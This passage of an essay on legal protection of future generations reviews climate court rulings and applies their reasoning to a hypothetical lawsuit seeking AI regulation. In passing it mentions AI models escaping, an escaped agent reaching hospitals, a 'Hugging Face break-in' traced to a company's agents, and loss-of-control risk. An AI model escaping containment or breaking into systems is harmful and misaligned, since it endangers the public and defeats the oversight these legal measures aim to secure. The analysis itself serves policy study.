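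The Maastricht Principles exclude living children from the definition of future generations but give them a special role, because they are closest in time to people not yet born. Basson and colleagues want children to be able to sue on behalf of future generations as well as themselves, but accept that this burden should not fall on children alone. If a lawyer brings such a case about AI, keeping the two sets of claims separate will help, because a government can't answer the children's own claims by arguing that the claimants do not exist yet.

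## What courts have decided in climate cases

Children have sued over forests and the climate, some claiming to represent people not yet born as well as themselves. These cases, more often than any others, have required judges to say whether future people have rights. Most judgments that mention future generations protect people who are already alive, but two well-known rulings went further.

### Oposa v. Factoran

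In 1990 a group of Filipino children, their parents and an environmental association sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to make him cancel every timber licence in the Philippines. According to their complaint, rainforest had covered about 53% of the country 25 years earlier, and old-growth forest now covered 2.8%. They relied on a clause of the 1987 constitution that requires the state to protect the people's right to a "balanced and healthful ecology". The children said they represented "their generation as well as generations yet unborn".

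The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought that the claimants had identified no specific legal right and that logging policy was a matter for politicians. The Supreme Court overruled him. Writing for the majority, Davide (1993), in *Oposa vs. Factoran*, held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for later generations. He based this on each generation's responsibility to the next. By asserting their own right to a sound environment, the children were also fulfilling their duty to protect that right for those who come later.

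This reasoning leaves it unclear whether unborn people already have the right or will have it once they are born. It also made no difference to the outcome, because the children could have sued as citizens whose forests were disappearing. The Supreme Court decided only that the case could go ahead. At that stage judges assume that the claimants' facts are true, so the children still had to prove them, and they had to bring the licence holders into the case before a judge could cancel any licences. Justice Feliciano agreed with the result but thought the right was too broad to enforce as it stood, since it could cover anything from car exhaust to coral reefs. He wanted the claimants to point to a more specific right.

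The claimants never took the case to trial. The number of timber licences fell, but the government had begun cancelling them before the ruling. The case had more influence on procedure. Under rules that the Supreme Court adopted in 2010, any Filipino citizen may bring an environmental case on behalf of others, including "generations yet unborn". Justice Marvic Leonen criticised this approach in a 2014 case about a reef damaged by an American warship, warning that a judgment might bind people who had no say in the arguments made for them. If a careless lawyer sued for the unborn and lost, a better-prepared one might not be able to bring the case again.

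### The Colombian Amazon

In 2018, 25 Colombians aged between 7 and 26 asked the courts to stop deforestation in the Amazon. They relied on their own rights to life, health and a healthy environment, and used the *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. A lower court rejected the claim, but the Supreme Court ruled in their favour that April.

The judges treated future generations as having environmental rights that limit what people may do today. They also declared that the Colombian Amazon has rights. They gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation, and five to draw up an "intergenerational pact" for the forest with the claimants, scientists and local communities.

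This ruling recognises the rights of the unborn at least as clearly as any other major climate ruling. But the judges defended those rights mainly by appealing to solidarity and the value of nature, which does not answer the objection that someone who does not exist cannot have anything, including rights. The young claimants' own rights might have been enough to justify the same orders.

The government missed the deadline for the pact, and the claimants went back to court. Deforestation in Colombia fell sharply in 2022 and 2023, then rose again in 2024. A change of government and the behaviour of armed groups in the region probably influenced these changes more than the ruling did. A court can order a ministry to write a plan much more easily than it can stop people from clearing land in a remote forest.

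### How Germany's carbon budget threatened later freedom

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court protected the future without giving rights to people not yet born. Its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) dealt with four complaints about the country's 2019 climate law. The claimants included children, people living on the German coast and islands, 15 people from Bangladesh and Nepal, and two environmental associations. The law required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits until then. For later years, it required the government to set further limits in 2025, with little guidance on how.

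The more obvious complaint was that Germany was doing too little to protect people's lives and health from climate change. The judges accepted that the state has such a duty but rejected the complaint. They find a violation of a duty to protect only if the state has done nothing, has chosen plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate measures, or has fallen well short of the goal. They found no violation here because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and had set targets.

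The claimants won on a different ground, their freedom after 2030. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The Basic Law's duty to protect the natural foundations of life, in Article 20a, includes limiting climate change. Parliament had adopted the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.
2. Nobody can yet remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, so a limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions. Government advisers estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards. This was its share, by population, of a world budget with a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C.
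3. The law allowed emissions equivalent to about 7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030, of which carbon dioxide itself makes up about 88%. That is a little over 6 billion tonnes, so Germany would have only about half a billion left.
4. At the rate expected for 2031, the remainder would barely last a year. The constitution would still require the state to limit warming, and almost everything people do causes some emissions. The state would therefore have to restrict travel, heating and work far more severely than today.
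5. Since the emissions are practically irreversible, the law of 2019 was already helping to determine how severe those restrictions would be.
6. The law therefore affected the claimants' freedom now, and parliament had to make sure that the later burden would be proportionate. It had not done so, because it had not properly planned the reductions after 2030.

A girl who was 15 at the time of the ruling will be 25 in 2031. Under the old law, she might hardly have been able to drive or heat her flat by then because older people had used up most of the emissions budget while she was at school. The judges said that one generation must not consume most of the budget, make only a small part of the effort to cut emissions and leave the next with what the claimants called an "emergency stop". They did not say that she would have a right to emit as much as older people had.

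The change of argument mattered because judges examine restrictions on freedom more strictly than failures to protect people. The court treated the restrictions of the 2030s as partly built into the 2019 law, so it could ask whether they were proportionate, and not only whether Germany had done something reasonable about the climate.

The judges also had to deal with a very uncertain carbon budget. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimated that from 2018 the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes and still have a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. But uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower that figure by as much as 400 billion tonnes. The judges therefore would not treat the 6.7 billion tonnes as an exact limit, and they found no breach of Article 20a itself. They also would not let the government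 ignore the estimate, since the true budget could just as well be smaller. They held that when harm may be serious or irreversible, legislators must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of it even before the science is settled.

Parliament had until the end of 2022 to correct the law and did so within a few months. It raised the 2030 target to 65%, added targets for the 2030s and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

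### What the German judges said about the unborn

The Federal Constitutional Court said the claimants were not asserting the rights of unborn people, who "do not yet carry any fundamental rights in the present". The state has a duty to protect future generations, but German lawyers call it an objective duty because it binds the state without giving anyone a personal right to enforce it. The two environmental associations, which appeared as "advocates of nature", had no standing.

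The objective duty in Article 20a still helped the claimants. Judges can enforce the article, which refers to responsibility towards future generations, but nobody can bring a constitutional complaint based on it alone. But once a living person shows that a law restricts her own freedom, the state must also prove that the law is compatible with Article 20a. Her case can therefore benefit people born in 2100, who have no right to bring it themselves.

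Because the successful claimants already existed, the judges did not have to address the non-identity problem or decide whether a right can exist before its holder does. But this argument covers only harms within the claimants' lifetimes, so a ten-year-old could complain about restrictions she might face in the 2090s, while nobody alive could complain about restrictions in 2200.

The argument also depends on Article 20a, which creates a constitutional duty to limit warming. Without that duty, using up the budget today would not oblige a later parliament to restrict anyone, because it could let emissions continue. The judges directly protected people's freedom from harsh climate laws, and only indirectly their safety from climate change.

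The claimants from Bangladesh and Nepal got much less. German laws of the 2030s will not restrict what they do, so they could not use the argument about freedom. The judges left open whether Germany had a duty to protect their lives and property from climate change, but held that it had not broken any such duty. One reason was that Germany can build dykes at home but not in Bangladesh, so its duties to people there could not be the same.

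*Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* describes the ruling as inventing a duty to respect living people's rights in the future. It also argues that the new reasoning cannot solve the older problem of how to divide the remaining carbon budget among countries. Dividing it by population, as the German advisers did, is only one method. If past emissions also counted, a country that had emitted a lot would get a smaller share, and its citizens' later freedom would be in danger sooner.

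### KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland

The leading European judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Four older women and an association of more than 2,000 older women argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy violated their rights to life and to private and family life. Older women are especially likely to fall ill or die in heatwaves.

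Under the European Convention on Human Rights, only someone who claims to be a victim can bring a case. A citizen cannot challenge a law merely because she thinks it is bad for everyone (an *actio popularis*). A person who fears a future violation can count as a victim only in highly exceptional circumstances, and needs convincing evidence that the violation is likely to affect her personally.

Climate change fits this rule badly because it affects practically everyone. The judges worried that letting everyone sue would lead courts to make climate policy in place of parliaments, but that if almost nobody could sue, even obvious failures by a government might never reach a judge. They also noted that the people climate change will affect most are poorly represented in today's politics.

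The judges were strict with individuals and more generous to associations. An individual must show that she is highly exposed to climate risks and urgently needs protection because no reasonable measures could reduce the harm. The four women failed this test because Switzerland had reduced heat deaths through information campaigns and other steps, and the women could take their own precautions.

An association can sue if it is lawfully established, if its purposes include defending people's human rights against climate change, and if it is qualified to represent members or other people in the country whose life, health or well-being is threatened. Those people do not have to pass the test for individuals. KlimaSeniorinnen met these conditions and won. The European Court of Human Rights' press release on the case, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*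 (2024), gives the vote as 16 to 1 that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. Switzerland had not worked out how much it could still emit, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had acted too late and inconsistently. The judges also found unanimously that the Swiss courts had violated the association's right of access to a court by failing to consider its case seriously.

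An association can complain on behalf of women who could not complain for themselves, which seems odd. Darian Pavli, one of the court's judges, answers this objection in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) by comparing the rule to class actions. If a company overcharges a million customers by €2 each, none of them has much reason to sue, but together they have lost €2 million. The comparison shows why collective cases are useful, but it doesn't fully explain why a woman with a serious heart condition should have to join an association to have her complaint heard.

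In the German case, by contrast, claimants could challenge restrictions that would affect almost everyone, because each claimant would also experience them personally. A healthy teenager could therefore bring a complaint in Germany that would almost certainly fail at the European Court.

#### To whom the duties are owed

The European Court of Human Rights has held that states owe their duties under the Convention to individuals who are alive and within their jurisdiction at the time, which excludes people not yet born. An association bringing a claim must also act for people in the country who face a threat, so it could not bring one for a woman who will be born in 2100.

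Future generations influenced the judgment in other ways. The judges said that later generations will probably bear a growing burden from today's failures and have no part in today's decisions. This supported letting associations sue and requiring governments to set intermediate targets on the way to net-zero emissions, so that they do not leave the hardest cuts to their successors. Governments should in principle reach net zero within about three decades. Völkerrechtsblog's *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations Rights* presents the judgment as an example of courts strengthening what states owe to holders of existing rights.

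On the same day, the judges rejected a case by six young people from Portugal against Portugal and 32 other countries. The claim against Portugal failed because they had not tried the Portuguese courts first, and the other claims failed because a country does not have jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its emissions affect them. A young person in Lisbon therefore can't use the Convention to challenge Germany's emissions, even though she is alive and will suffer from them.

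International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* records that in August 2024 the Swiss government claimed it already met the judgment's climate requirements, criticised the court's interpretation of the Convention, and opposed wider standing for associations.

Later rulings have mostly confirmed the pattern. Verfassungsblog lists cases against Italy, Germany, Austria and Norway in which individuals failed the test. In the Norwegian case, *Greenpeace Nordic*, associations had standing to challenge how the government had assessed oil exploration in the Barents Sea, but they lost. In an Austrian case, the court held that nobody has a Convention right to a particular measure, such as a ban on selling fossil fuels. By June 2026, the court had not decided a second case on whether a country's climate policy as a whole was adequate. None of these later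 rulings had given rights to the unborn.

### The advisory opinions of 2025

Two international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change in 2025. An advisory opinion answers a legal question instead of deciding a dispute. It does not bind states as a judgment does, but governments and national judges often follow it.

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what states must do about the climate emergency. In opinion OC-32/25, the judges derived a right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment. Each person holds this right individually. As a collective right, it also protects the shared interest of present and future generations, and of other species, in a stable climate. States must leave later generations conditions that give them similar opportunities to develop. By four votes to three, the judges also recognised nature as a holder of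 rights.

This gives future people more protection than the European judges did, because their interest is part of what the right protects. It still does not give a particular person who will be born in 2100 a claim today. A collective interest may be easier to defend than individual rights, since nobody has to know who will be born. But it is less clear who may enforce it, or what happens when present and later members of the group want different things.

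The UN General Assembly put questions to the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, after a campaign led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu. One question was about the legal consequences for "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations" when states cause serious harm to the climate. The judges unanimously answered that states have binding duties under both treaties and customary law to prevent such harm. A state that breaks these duties may have to stop what it is doing and pay compensation.

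They were more careful about future generations, treating fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing rules. Governments must therefore give due regard to the interests of later generations when they carry out their climate duties. This resembles the modest requirement that Caroline Foster looked for in international law. The judges did not say in the opinion that future people have rights of their own, and they did not create a procedure for anyone to claim compensation on behalf of future people.

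Pavli thinks the European judges have been more demanding than the others in one respect. The advisory opinions mostly require states to make a serious effort, whereas the European duty to reach net-zero emissions by about 2050 comes close to requiring a result. The European court may therefore do more for people born in 2100 than courts that express more concern for them, even though it is the court that most clearly limits its duties to people alive today.

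### Three kinds of result

The rulings fall into three groups, although *Oposa* and OC-32/25 fit the first only in part.

| Result | Ruling | What future people gained |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of the unborn recognised | Colombian Supreme Court (2018) | Environmental rights that limit what people may do today |
| Rights of the unborn recognised, in part | *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993) | Living children may sue for them, but it is unclear whether they have the right already |
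| Rights of the unborn recognised, in part | Inter-American Court, OC-32/25 (2025) | A collective interest within the right to a healthy climate, in an advisory opinion |
| Living claimants' future interests protected | German Federal Constitutional Court (2021) | No rights; a duty on the state that they cannot enforce themselves |
| Intergenerational fairness used only to interpret other duties | *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024) | No rights; a reason to let associations sue for the living and to require early targets |
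| Intergenerational fairness used only to interpret other duties | International Court of Justice (2025) | No rights of their own; states must give their interests due regard |

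## Applying these arguments to AI regulation

Climate claimants won partly because they could give judges numbers, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide that Germany could still emit. To see how far their arguments apply to AI, suppose that in 2028 an association with 3,000 members, aged from 8 to 85, sues a European state. A company there is training models that could do serious damage if they escaped or someone misused them. The state doesn't license or inspect such companies, or require them to test their models. It belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, whose members could answer that the AI Act already covers these models. The association relies on the rights to life and to private and family life. It starts in the national courts and can apply to the European Court of Human Rights if it loses.

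| What judges could use | Climate | Nearest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed science | IPCC reports, with summaries that governments approve line by line | International AI Safety Report | Agreement on how likely a catastrophe is |
| A quantity to limit | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Computing power used in training | A stable link between the quantity and the danger |
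| A target | Temperature goals of the Paris Agreement | Developers' own risk thresholds | Agreement between states |
| A record of harm | Measured warming and deaths in heatwaves | Incident reports | A basis for estimating much larger disasters |

### Who could sue

An association that brought a case about AI to the European Court of Human Rights might lack standing. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the judges let an association act for people who could not sue themselves, but they tied this to the special features of climate change. They refused to extend it to the associations in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), a case about illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, and rejected their complaints. People living in the affected towns could sue, and they won.

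The AI association could reply that escaped software, like carbon dioxide, doesn't stay in one district. But the judges accepted climate associations partly because the people who will suffer most from climate change have little say in today's politics. If AI might kill everyone within ten years, today's voters are in as much danger as anyone, and the judges might tell them to rely on their votes rather than the courts.

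A member who sued alone would have to show that she was especially exposed, which would be difficult if the disaster could kill everybody. She would have a better chance with a complaint about a smaller disaster. A man who needs dialysis three times a week, for example, is in more danger than most people if an AI agent disables his hospital's computers. National rules on standing may also be more generous. Civil society groups brought the SyRI case in the Netherlands, so the association's best chance may be in its own country's courts.

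### What the state could have foreseen

The state could hardly claim that it had no warning. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If the defendant's own ministers have made such speeches, the association can use them as evidence. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that most experts who warn of an existential threat don't call it likely, but say only that the risk is unclear and that nobody can rule it out.

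This evidence is much weaker than the evidence in the climate cases. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio after the Bletchley summit, is the closest thing to an IPCC report. It is useful on what current systems can do and how well safeguards work. However, it acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and the state's lawyers would certainly point this out.

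*Cannavacciuolo* would help the association. The judges held that Italy still had a duty to protect life even though nobody could prove that the waste had made any particular resident ill. But nobody doubted that the dumping had happened or that the waste was toxic. For AI, the nearest equivalent to these established facts is the record of incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, a judge could reasonably find that the next escaped agent might reach a hospital or a water company, but no record supports the further steps from there to extinction.

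The association should therefore argue mainly from the narrower danger. It would lose little by doing so, because the rules it wants, such as compulsory testing and secure containment, would reduce both dangers.

### What the state should have done

The European judges could fault Switzerland for not working out a carbon budget, but an AI budget would be much harder to define. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, and the EU and California already use it to decide which models their rules cover. But a given amount of computing produces more capable models every year as methods improve, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. A fixed limit on computing would therefore become a weaker rule each year, even if judges enforced it. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, for example, a limit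 set in 2028 would by 2032 allow a model that would have needed 16 times as much computing in 2028.

Developers' own thresholds are another possible standard. Several leading companies have published policies that name certain abilities, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. If the company in this case has such a policy and the state has nobody to check whether it complies, the association could argue that the state is ignoring a danger the company itself has recognised. However, a company can rewrite its policy, and would have a reason to make it vaguer if judges started to rely on it.

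Judges are more likely to examine the state's procedures. They can ask whether it assessed the danger, passed rules and gave someone the power to enforce them, without deciding how much risk is acceptable. This state has done nothing, so it would fail even the lenient test that German judges apply to duties to protect. If it passed a modest law on testing and incident reports before the hearing, it would probably win.

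The younger members could also try the argument that succeeded in Germany, about their freedom later in life:

1. Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them.
2. In the 2030s the state will still have a duty to protect people's lives.
3. By then it will be able to do so only by monitoring what large numbers of people do with their computers.
4. By allowing publication now, the state is already restricting the members' future privacy.

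The argument is attractive because the members would be complaining about a loss of freedom, which is easier to picture than extinction. Its weak point is the third step. The German judges could predict later restrictions from a carbon budget, but a government facing an AI-assisted pathogen would have more options. It might develop vaccines faster or supervise the companies that make DNA to order, which might make mass monitoring unnecessary.

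### Whether regulation would have helped

The state would argue that its own rules can't make the world safe. Suppose that five companies in five countries each have a 0.2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that regulation could halve the risk from the company in this state. The worldwide annual risk would fall from about 1% to 0.9%. That reduction might be enough, because the judges in the Swiss case asked only whether reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not for proof that better policies would have prevented it.

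But regulation could drive the company abroad. If it moved to a country with no rules, the worldwide risk would stay at 1%, or rise if the company became more careless. Factories can leave to avoid carbon limits too, but an AI company has much less to move. The association would need evidence that the company would accept the rules and stay. Its case would be even harder against a country with no leading developer, because that country can control the AI its hospitals use but not what a company in California trains.

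In one way, causation is easier to prove for AI than for climate change. Investigators can sometimes trace an AI incident to one company's agents, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in, whereas a heatwave results from emissions all over the world.

Legislators can act before harm occurs. In Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter, a law professor, explains that someone who sets fire to a house may be punishable for endangering life even if the house was empty. He suggests that the same reasoning might apply to developing very powerful AI without making sure it will not go "horribly wrong". However, that would be a case against the developer, whereas the association is suing the state.

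### What a court could order

If the association won at the European Court, the judges would probably declare a violation and let the state choose its own rules, as they did with Switzerland. But they can also order specific measures, as in *Cannavacciuolo*, where they gave Italy two years to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform. A similar order would suit AI, because inspectors and a public register of incidents would be useful even if a catastrophe were impossible.

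Delay is a serious problem. The Swiss women first petitioned their government in 2016 and won in 2024. At that pace, a case begun in 2028 would end in 2036, long after the company had replaced the models that prompted it. A judgment requiring competent inspectors would still be useful then, but one about a particular model or amount of computing might not be.

### The same case for people not yet born

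If the association sued only on behalf of people who have not been born, the European Court would reject the case immediately, because states owe their duties under the Convention to people who are alive. A few national courts might be more receptive. The Environmental Law Institute counts the Supreme Court of Pakistan, in a 2016 case, among the handful that have granted standing to future generations.

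Judges who accepted the case would hear mostly the same evidence as before. The association's youngest member will be 80 in 2100, so living claimants can already complain about almost any danger that experts can foresee. The association also could not add claims for people who would never be born because of extinction.

The second version does add harms that start or continue after today's children are dead. Suppose that in 2028 the state lets a company run its courts with an AI system, under a contract that no later government can cancel. By 2130 almost everyone subject to those courts will have been born after the contract was signed. Living claimants can complain only about harm during their own lifetimes, so covering the whole period would require a claim for later people. The state also could not reply that voters had accepted the contract, since the people of 2130 had no vote in 2028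 and cannot undo it.

Predictions about AI a century ahead are mostly guesswork. A claim on behalf of future generations is therefore stronger when today's decision itself makes the later harm nearly certain, as the contract does, than when the claim depends on forecasting a disaster.

### A ban on publishing a dangerous model

Measures against catastrophic risk can restrict the rights of people alive now. Suppose the state responds to the lawsuit by banning publication of the weights of any model that, in an official test, gives an amateur substantial help in making a deadly pathogen. Sara, a medical researcher, has adapted such a model to diagnose rare diseases. She wants to publish it so that hospitals without reliable internet access can run it on their own computers. The ban keeps a useful technology from patients. It may also restrict her freedom of expression, although it isn't settled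 whether a file of numbers that nobody can read counts as expression.

Judges would apply the same proportionality test to Sara's complaint as in *Glukhin*. The ban has to be clear enough for her to know in advance whether it covers her model. A law against "dangerous models" would be too vague, but one with a published test and a stated pass mark might be clear enough. Preventing mass deaths is a legitimate aim. It is harder to say whether a milder measure would work. Perhaps Sara could remove the biological knowledge that makes the model dangerous, or give copies only to hospitals that agree to protect them. If either would be about as safe as a ban, the state doesn't need to ban publication in her case.

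If neither would, the judges have to weigh the danger against the loss to Sara and her patients. They would consider how reliable the official test is, whether she can appeal against its result, and how long the ban lasts. A government can lift a ban after two years if the fears prove exaggerated, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a good reason to accept a temporary ban, and it depends only on the interests of people alive today.

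The state might also want to count everyone who could be born in the next million years. If judges let it add them up as longtermists do, the test would stop working, because even a tiny chance of saving so many people would outweigh Sara's research and almost any other use of a right.

A more reasonable approach is to count unborn people's interests as making the aim more important, without relaxing any other part of the test. The state would still need a clear law, evidence that the model is dangerous and a reason why milder measures would not be enough. The Maastricht Principles point in this direction, since they do not allow measures for future people to nullify the rights of the living. People born later would also have interests on both sides, because they would be safer if nobody could download the means to make a pathogen but would benefit from the treatments that open research produces.

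Monitoring computing power raises the same conflict over privacy. Requiring data centres to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations would affect a few very large companies and need not reveal anything about anyone's private life. But if the computing needed for a dangerous model halves every year, it will fall to about a thousandth of its original level in ten years. To keep catching such models, the state would have to lower its threshold until it was monitoring universities, small firms and eventually people at home. The people this monitoring was meant to protect would also have to live under it. A court's approval of the first threshold therefore shouldn't count as approval of later ones.

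### Protection without rights

A legislature can protect future people without giving them rights, for instance by writing an objective into the constitution, as Germany did. Of the constitutions that mention future generations, 62% do so in connection with the environment, and only 22% mention them without linking them to another theme (Araujo and Koessler, *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, 2021, cited in Winter and Eric Martínez, *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). An objective to protect the natural foundations of life might cover an engineered crop disease but would hardly cover AI courts that nobody can overrule.

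A reader objected in a comment on the article that nobody can foresee the distant future well enough to define a violation, so provisions protecting future generations remain "mission statements". He cited Article 20a of Germany's constitution as an example. German judges had relied on that provision the year before to overturn part of the climate law, but they had a carbon budget to work with. The objection is much stronger for AI, which has no equivalent measure.

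Promises to future generations also go unfulfilled, as Alemanno (2024) complains in *Protecting Future People's Future*. Winter cites Nigeria and South Sudan, which provided for special funds in their constitutions but never created them. He also mentions that the average constitution lasts only 16 years. He guesses that the best strategy is to connect the rights of people in the far future with those of people alive now.

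#### The Welsh Act and parliamentary bodies

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to set well-being objectives and consider the long-term effects of their decisions. An independent commissioner advises them and can review what they do. A body that rejects the commissioner's recommendations has to publish its reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and the environmental damage, so her influence on the decision is unclear.

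The act is difficult to enforce in court. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let claimants use it to challenge the closure of a school, because its duties were too general for individuals to enforce. The act also applies only to public bodies. A Welsh council that planned to score benefit claims with the same software for twenty years would have to consider the effects on children not yet born, but a company training a dangerous model in Cardiff would have no duties under it.

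Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. It studies long-term questions such as new technology but does not normally handle bills. In Britain, an informal group of members of parliament has campaigned for future generations. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) reports that, with one year of a full-time employee's work, the group supported a bill like the Welsh act for the whole United Kingdom and pressed for a parliamentary committee on risk. The bill did not become law, but Parliament set up the committee.

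People alive today can abolish any of these bodies. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006.

#### Impact assessments and HUDERIA

Requiring officials to write down how a decision will affect later generations is cheaper than creating a commissioner. The Council of Europe has a method, called HUDERIA, for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) was an early proposal for it from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London. A project team would have answered questions about its system and examined any risks that its answers flagged. Effects lasting more than 60 years, across future generations, would have counted as a "major circumstantial risk factor". Effects lasting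 20 to 60 years had the same grade, so a system that affected people not yet born would not have ranked above one that affected today's children into middle age.

The Council of Europe approved the final HUDERIA methodology in February 2025 and a set of supporting checklists a year later. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has assessors judge each possible effect by its probability and severity. Severity depends on how serious the harm is, its scope and whether it can be reversed. Scope includes the "time frame of the impacts" as well as the number and vulnerability of the people affected, but the definition doesn't specify a number of years. One official could therefore examine a surveillance system's effects over ten years and another over a hundred, and both would be following the method. The reversibility criterion may protect people born later better, because a system that nobody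 can dismantle should score badly however short the period assessed.

HUDERIA has no legal effect. Countries that join the Council's AI convention may use all of it, part of it or some other method.

### What law professors think

Martínez and Winter asked 516 law professors in the English-speaking world to rate, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups and how much it should. For people living more than 100 years from now, the professors wanted about three times as much protection as they thought the law provides. That would roughly match the protection they thought living people have today.

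According to the Environmental Law Institute, 68% of the professors saw a reasonable basis in existing law for giving standing to people living up to 100 years from now, and 51% saw one for people living later than that. The first group could include children already born, so the 51% is the better guide to support for the unborn. On climate change, 84% thought the law had feasible and predictable ways to influence the long-term future, but only 56% thought so about AI. Winter attributes the difference to our knowing much more about limiting climate change than about making advanced AI do what people intend.

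Some of the answers are inconsistent. About 75% of the professors agreed that law in general could predictably influence the world more than 100 years ahead, but 86% agreed when asked about environmental law. Since environmental law is part of the law, anyone who accepted the second claim should have accepted the first. Winter suspects the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to judge a specific claim more likely than a more general one.

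Martínez and Winter (2023), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, conclude from this and other surveys, including one of American adults, that both experts and the public widely accept that the law can and should do much more for the long-term future. Their Verfassungsblog article calls this a "democratic mandate". That is too strong, because the ratings required no trade-offs. A professor could give people in 2200 a score of 80 without lowering anyone else's score or saying whether Sara should be allowed to publish her model. The question about "welfare" also covered rights, interests and well-being, so a high score doesn't necessarily show support for rights. Winter also founded the Legal Priorities Project, which focuses on protecting future generations, so it would be useful for researchers with no stake in the result to repeat the survey and ask what people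 would give up.
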